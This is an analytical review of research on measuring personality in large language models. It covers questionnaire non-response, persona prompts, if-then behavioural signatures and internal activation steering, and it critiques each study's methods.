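Some questionnaire items have no obvious answer for a language model. A person asked whether she starts conversations at parties can recall parties she has attended, but a chatbot has attended none and usually waits for the user to write first. *Personality Without Persons* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions that a high or low score leaves open: whether Big Five questionnaires describe language models appropriately, whether they capture differences between models, and whether they reflect the internal factors they are meant to measure in people.

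In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine networks seven questionnaires, 157 items in all, five times each in Chinese and in English. The prompt forbade role-play and said to answer "N/A" if an item had no stable counterpart in an AI, so the results describe the default assistant.

The models gave no usable answer to 13.3% of items overall. The rate was 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. For Kimi K2, it rose from 6.5% in Chinese to 34.1% in English. Missing answers were most common on one extraversion scale (35.6%) and on emotional stability (27.4%), which are among the traits that persona studies measure most often. They were rare on scales for social dominance or sadistic impulses (below 3.4%).

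These rates understate how often the networks declined. The researchers resubmitted an item up to four times after an "N/A", a refusal or an unreadable reply, and kept the first valid answer. If a network declines an item 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, it declines all five attempts only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The other 67% of the time, the item is scored like any other. Fedorinina and colleagues went further and chose the prompt that produced the fewest refusals. This fills in more of the dataset but hides the networks' uncertainty about whether the questions apply.

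Missing answers also affect the remaining scores. Shao and colleagues averaged whatever valid answers a network gave on each scale, so one network's extraversion score might come from ten items and another's from three. Networks also tended to score higher on respect for authority and loyalty, and lower on fairness and agreeableness, when tested in Chinese.

A small change in prompt wording also mattered. The first version asked the model to "decide" how accurately a statement described it, and the second asked it to "indicate" this. GPT-5.4's answers changed little between the two, while some other models' answers changed more. Shao and colleagues ran the second version about two months after the first, so provider updates could explain part of the difference.

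The profiles were nevertheless distinctive. Networks differed on 19 of the 20 scales, and a classifier trained on four rounds of answers identified which network had produced the fifth about 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. The pattern of unanswered items alone was enough to identify the network in 67% to 78% of cases. Accuracy was lower across languages, reaching at most 78%. This is good evidence that networks have recognisable ways of answering questionnaires, but it may not reveal any other disposition. Shao and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish when these profiles predict conduct in other tasks.

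### The case for induced traits

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues give the most developed defence of questionnaires in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in revised form in 2025. They argue that testers should check whether a questionnaire works for a given network instead of assuming either way. They tested 18 networks from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, which differed in size and training.

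Each network repeatedly completed two personality questionnaires of different lengths and theoretical traditions, along with eleven tests of related qualities. The researchers then checked reliability, which includes whether items meant to measure the same trait get consistent answers, and construct validity, which is whether scores relate to other measures as theory predicts. For example, a network that scores high on extraversion in one questionnaire should also score high in the other. If its answers were arbitrary, or if it agreed with every statement, these relationships would tend not to hold.

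Bin Tareaf credits this work with showing that a prompt can induce a chosen level of a trait and that a questionnaire can detect that level. This counters the claim that language models' questionnaire scores are always meaningless. Han and colleagues' results support the finding, since their personas shifted the intended traits strongly and in the right direction.

But the battery compares test answers with other test answers, and Mischel objected that such answers predict behaviour only weakly. A language model that has learned how people describe themselves could reproduce the links between extraversion and the eleven related tests without acting like an extravert anywhere else. This kind of construct validity is therefore compatible with a sycophancy coefficient near zero. Serapio-García and colleagues also validated different models from the ones Han and colleagues tested, and both sets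 are now old, so neither study settles the question for current systems.

### When the character gets the credit

Suppose a tester runs one network many times as its default self and as an agreeable character, with these invented results:

| | Default | Agreeable character | Standard deviation between runs | Persona's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated agreeableness, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 86% |
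| Dilemmas on which it gives in to the user | 40% | 41% | 5 points | 1% |

A tester who saw only the first row would report that the behaviour belongs to the character and that another persona would change it. The second row shows that the network gives in about equally often either way, so a company that replaced the agreeable character with a stubborn one to get a chatbot that gives in less often would probably be disappointed. ANIMASK raises the same concern, because its characters' scores in interviews about who they were did not predict their choices in the story.

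A questionnaire can also miss a change in behaviour. In their second experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues measured the ADHD personas at several points in an 18-turn conversation. Between turns 6 and 18, characters with severe symptoms raised their own scores by an average of 0.2 points on the 36-point scale, while outside ratings of their writing fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the prompt format. The characters still described themselves as severely affected after the symptoms had partly faded from their writing.

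Questionnaires remain useful for checking whether a persona prompt has had any effect. Bin Tareaf required every network in his simulations to pass such a check, and warned that a personality confirmed by a questionnaire may not last through a long interaction. When a network passes, the tester still has to observe its behaviour before attributing any of it to the character.

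## Do language models show stable if-then patterns?

A language model that acts boldly in one context and timidly in another may still be behaving systematically, as the children at the summer camp were. Researchers have begun to look for similar if-then patterns in these models.

Variation across contexts may be noise, in which case it won't recur when the test is repeated. It may also come from the prompt. If a prompt says that a character has just lost her job, almost any network will portray her as anxious. Even if a pattern recurs and is distinctive enough to count as an if-then signature, the tester has to work out whether it comes from the network, the character or the combination of the two.

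### Reddit users and a floor of 25%

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, started with the Reddit users whom Harry and Feng later studied, and had GPT-4o estimate 26 traits, values and attitudes to risk from features of each post. Differences between users accounted for 26% to 28% of the variance, and changes within the same user accounted for the other 72% to 74%. They conclude that a person's momentary state affects these scores two to three times as much as lasting traits do.

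Harry and Feng's figure for the same data is much lower, about 1%, because they corrected for having only three posts per user. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that having so few posts inflates the share. Even if scores were random, users' three-post averages would vary, with a third of the variance of individual scores. An uncorrected comparison can therefore attribute (1/3)/(1/3 + 1), or 25%, to persons even if there are no lasting differences between them. When Harry and colleagues combined their two scoring methods, the shares for all 26 scales were between 25% and 30%.

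The correction leaves almost all the variance within persons, but it doesn't show how much of that is noise. Harry and colleagues argue that noise would have produced more varied results across the 26 scales. With so many users, however, pure noise would give a share close to 25% on every scale. The average correlation between scores from their two methods on individual scales was also only .06.

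Posts in forums about depression and suicide scored higher on neuroticism than posts in a general forum, which is better evidence of a real signal. But users share this effect, just as most children react similarly to teasing. Subtracting each forum's average from the scores left 73% of the variance within users. The data can't show whether this remainder reflects personal patterns or error, because each user's three posts came from three different forums. A wide spread of states fits Whole Trait Theory, but it doesn't establish that any user's pattern recurs.

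Harry and Feng also tested whether a simulated user's reaction to a forum matched the real user's, after removing general levels, the forum's usual effect and reactions typical of that type of person. With fixed personas, the average correlation was about .03. A single post may be too noisy to reveal the real user's reaction, so the low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the simulation failed.

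### Are networks blind to states?

Harry and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B six fixed profiles, including a distressed, anxious person and a driven, assertive one. Each model answered 127 questions once with each profile and once without any. Software scored how similar the answers to each question were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. The average scores were .77 for Llama, .82 for GPT-4o and .85 for Qwen. Harry and colleagues call the models "state-blind" because their answers seem to change when a profile is present but stay much the same whichever profile it is.

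They interpret this as anxious and confident users receiving the same advice. But the prompt instructed the network to answer as the person in the profile, so the experiment tests how differently the network plays six characters rather than how it treats six users.

It is also only weak evidence that the characters were alike. All six profiles moved the answers about equally far from those given without a profile, but they could have moved them in different directions. Even the three most similar pairs of profiles had average similarities of .82 to .83, compared with about .79 between a profile and no profile. The characters therefore differed from one another almost as much as from the default. Similarity scores also miss some disagreements, since two people who disagree about military spending use many of the same words.

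With one answer per combination, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to chance. If two runs with the same profile also had a similarity of .83, the profiles would indeed have almost no effect on the networks, whereas a similarity of .95 would clearly show that they have some effect.

Questions that drew varied answers from one network also tended to draw varied answers from the others. The similarity scores of different networks correlated .63 on average across questions. A tester with only one network might mistake its uneven reactions for a signature, although much of the unevenness comes from the questions.

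### Places, life events and the instruction to "immerse yourself"

*PTCBENCH* varies the context more directly, using six places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six life events, such as marriage or unemployment. Four language models and two agent systems, which add software for planning and carrying out tasks, completed a Big Five questionnaire before and after a prompt placed them in these contexts, producing 39,240 records. After a divorce prompt, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion score fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism score rose by 11.6, on scales with a maximum of 60.

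The researchers ran each assessment three times and repeated those with unstable results. In context, single-run reliability ranged from .64 for GPT-4o-mini to .91 for the agent system AutoGen. Large shifts like those after divorce are therefore unlikely to be just noise, although rerunning unstable assessments makes the scores look steadier than they are.

Obedience to the prompt is harder to rule out. The prompt includes the instruction "Immerse yourself fully in this situation" and a statement that the place and event might influence the network's answers. It also includes the network's earlier scores and some of its earlier answers, which could pull the new answers back towards the old ones. The size of a shift may partly reflect how the network weighs the instructions against its earlier results.

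If networks are simply following the prompt, they should react to the events in similar ways. The reported changes in extraversion, in standard deviations, fit that prediction:

| Life event | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Birth of a child | −2.4 | 0.5 |
| Divorce | −18.5 | −1.7 |
| New relationship | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Marriage | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Graduation | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Unemployment | −13.0 | −1.5 |

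The two columns correlate at .98. Gemini 2.0 Flash has nearly the same profile as GPT-4o-mini, with larger swings, so someone who tested only GPT-4o-mini might mistake its withdrawal after divorce and unemployment for a signature. Standardising within each event would remove this shared reaction, but only with more than two models.

The figures for the other two models are too doubtful to help. GPT-OSS-120b's changes in extraversion are 1.6 times Gemini's in all six places, allowing for rounding, and the standard errors are identical. Across the life events, Claude Sonnet 4's changes in extraversion are 1.5 times the human figures. The same table shows Claude's neuroticism falling slightly after divorce, but the text reports a rise of more than 14 points. Independent measurements would rarely produce such constant ratios, so the comparison of Gemini with GPT-4o-mini also needs caution.

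Results from the agent systems suggest that an if-then pattern may not depend on the model's weights alone. AutoGen ran on GPT-4o-mini, yet its conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several places, while GPT-4o-mini by itself typically lost about 2. The software and instructions around the model differed, so a company that tests only the model may learn little about how its agent will react.

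The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini play characters with different preset personalities. Divorce raised neuroticism by 6.2 points in characters with a low preset and by 3.6 in those with a medium one, but lowered it by 2.7 in those with a high one. The limits of the scale could explain why these reactions look distinctive. Characters with a low preset started at 13.5, near the bottom, and those with a high one at 55.1, near the top, so both groups had little room to move except towards the middle.

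### Changing a feature inside the network

A language model might consistently give sociable advice about parties, offices and train journeys because of one underlying tendency, or because it learned a separate habit for each. We can't tell which from its behavior alone. Zhang, Wang and Su looked for a common cause by intervening inside DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

The researchers chose candidate features by comparing opposite reactions to the same situations, which makes it less likely that a feature responds to parties rather than to extraversion. They kept a candidate only if changing it visibly altered the network's answers in the expected way.

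The intervention adds a fixed amount to the network's internal activity at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha m d$$

Here *h* is the original activity, *d* is the direction associated with the feature, and *m* is the feature's highest recorded activation. The researchers choose α, which turns the feature up when positive and down when negative.

In each new situation, a user asks for advice. The table gives the percentage of valid answers in which the model chose an option typical of someone high in the trait.

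| Trait | Feature turned down | Unaltered | Feature turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 63% | 71% | 78% |
| Conscientiousness | 83% | 87% | 90% |
| Extraversion | 40% | 45% | 66% |
| Neuroticism | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Openness | 52% | 52% | 54% |

For extraversion and neuroticism, this is good evidence that one internal feature can influence advice across many situations. At least 94% of answers remained valid throughout, so the intervention didn't produce these results by making the text incoherent. It had a negligible effect on openness, while a persona prompt raised that trait from 40% to 62%.

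Turning up extraversion also affected performance on wider social tasks, improving expressive skill and perspective taking but making the model worse at managing details. Zhang, Wang and Su compare these gains and losses with findings about people. These uneven effects resemble a profile, but they would count as a signature only if the same pattern recurred with new tasks of each kind.

The advice results pool all the situations, so they measure the overall level of a trait, not how it varies across situations. The rise in extraverted answers from 45% to 66% could be spread evenly or come mainly from advice about parties. The experiment also doesn't show that the feature normally controls the advice, since altering it could change the advice even if the network usually relies on something else. A researcher could check whether the feature's activity predicts the network's choices when nobody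 alters it.

The intervention also does not show whose tendency the feature represents. The researchers found it using descriptions of how various people might react. The network may use the same feature to portray any extravert, in which case the feature would be weak evidence of the network's own preferences. The experiment covered only one network, though others might have equivalent features.

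In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons, or individual computing units, involved in a trait vary considerably with the topic. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B opposite personality prompts and compared neuron activity across 30 topics. For each topic, they identified the neurons involved as those whose frequency of activity differed by more than 10 percentage points between the two prompts.

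Wei and colleagues mapped the activity for 1,200 questions on each of four topics and found that questions on the same topic formed clusters. They interpret this as a consistent link between situation and behaviour. But their mapping method finds differences between labelled groups, so some clustering is expected. Questions about the same topic also share vocabulary, which could produce similar activity whatever the personality. The analysis measures activity inside each network, so it doesn't test whether the network's behaviour has a recurring and distinctive profile.

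Adjusting neurons according to the question's topic controlled personality better than a neuron-based method that ignores topics. The average personality scores were 9.59 and 9.43 out of 10, respectively, and 9.26 and 9.09 on a second benchmark. These gains suggest that the situation affects how a network expresses a trait, though only slightly on these tests.

### One network and two characters

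Brennan and Cheong attribute if-then patterns to the character's description, because all their characters share one build. In their example, a sceptical character and a warm, earnest one each advised a user on how to respond to a friend's weak novel and what to do about a coworker who takes credit for the user's work. Brennan and Cheong list 14 pieces of advice, of which eight came from both characters, four only from the sceptic, and two only from the earnest character. The sceptic's four included collecting evidence before involving a manager. Brennan and Cheong call the sceptic's conditional advice a behavioural signature.

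However, the conditions are in the advice, not in the character's behaviour. "If your coworker is malicious, document everything" tells the user to adapt to circumstances. To show an if-then signature, the sceptic would have to behave differently across situations, perhaps by giving more warnings than other characters about workplace disputes but fewer about friends. The sceptic added self-protective advice in both cases, which looks more like a general tendency. Two prompts are also too few to show a profile, and the example doesn't include fresh prompts of each kind.

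Even if a pattern recurred, a study of one network could show only that changing the description changed the pattern on that network. In an invented example, a tester measures, in percentage points, how much more often the sceptic gives a warning than the earnest character does.

| | Workplace disputes | Feedback to friends |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 40 | 10 |
| Network B, if the description produces the same pattern everywhere | 40 | 10 |
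| Network B, if the pattern depends on the network | 10 | 40 |

A tester who has only network A can't choose between the last two rows. Repeating the experiment a thousand times would make the 40 and the 10 more precise but provide no information about network B. Changing the description changed the behaviour, so in that sense the difference between the characters comes from their descriptions. But the behaviour also depends on how the network interprets each description, and it may interpret "sceptical" differently in different situations.

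The eight shared pieces of advice have the same problem. Brennan and Cheong note that characters on one model inherit its default dispositions, which could explain why both characters recommended a calm conversation with the coworker. But this is sensible advice, so a different model might give it too.

### Which experiments could detect a signature

None of these studies meets the full standard for a signature in either networks or characters.

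| Study | Repeated runs | Standardised within contexts | Compared networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry and colleagues | No, one answer per combination | No, only the Reddit scores had forum averages removed | Three |
| *PTCBENCH* | Yes, at least three | No, compared each context with a baseline | Four, with unreliable figures for at least two |
| Zhang, Wang and Su | None in the main results | No, but matched situations when finding features | No, one network |
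| Wei and colleagues | Many questions per topic, but no behaviour profiles | No | Two, analysed separately |
| Brennan and Cheong | None in the signature example | No | No, one network |

A better test could use Harry and colleagues' 50 everyday dilemmas, which fall into ten kinds, including workplace ethics, privacy and confronting other people. A tester could give them to ten networks under the same six profiles and the default, with five runs of each combination, to collect 17,500 answers. Scoring what each answer recommends would be more informative than scoring its similarity to other answers.

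The tester could then standardise the scores across networks given the same profile, split the dilemmas of each kind into two halves, and work out each network's pattern of highs and lows from each half. If a network's pattern matched between the halves, it would be more than noise or a reaction common to all ten networks. If it also matched across the six profiles, the tester would have reason to attribute it to the network. If it recurred only when the network played the anxious character, it would be specific to that combination of network and character.
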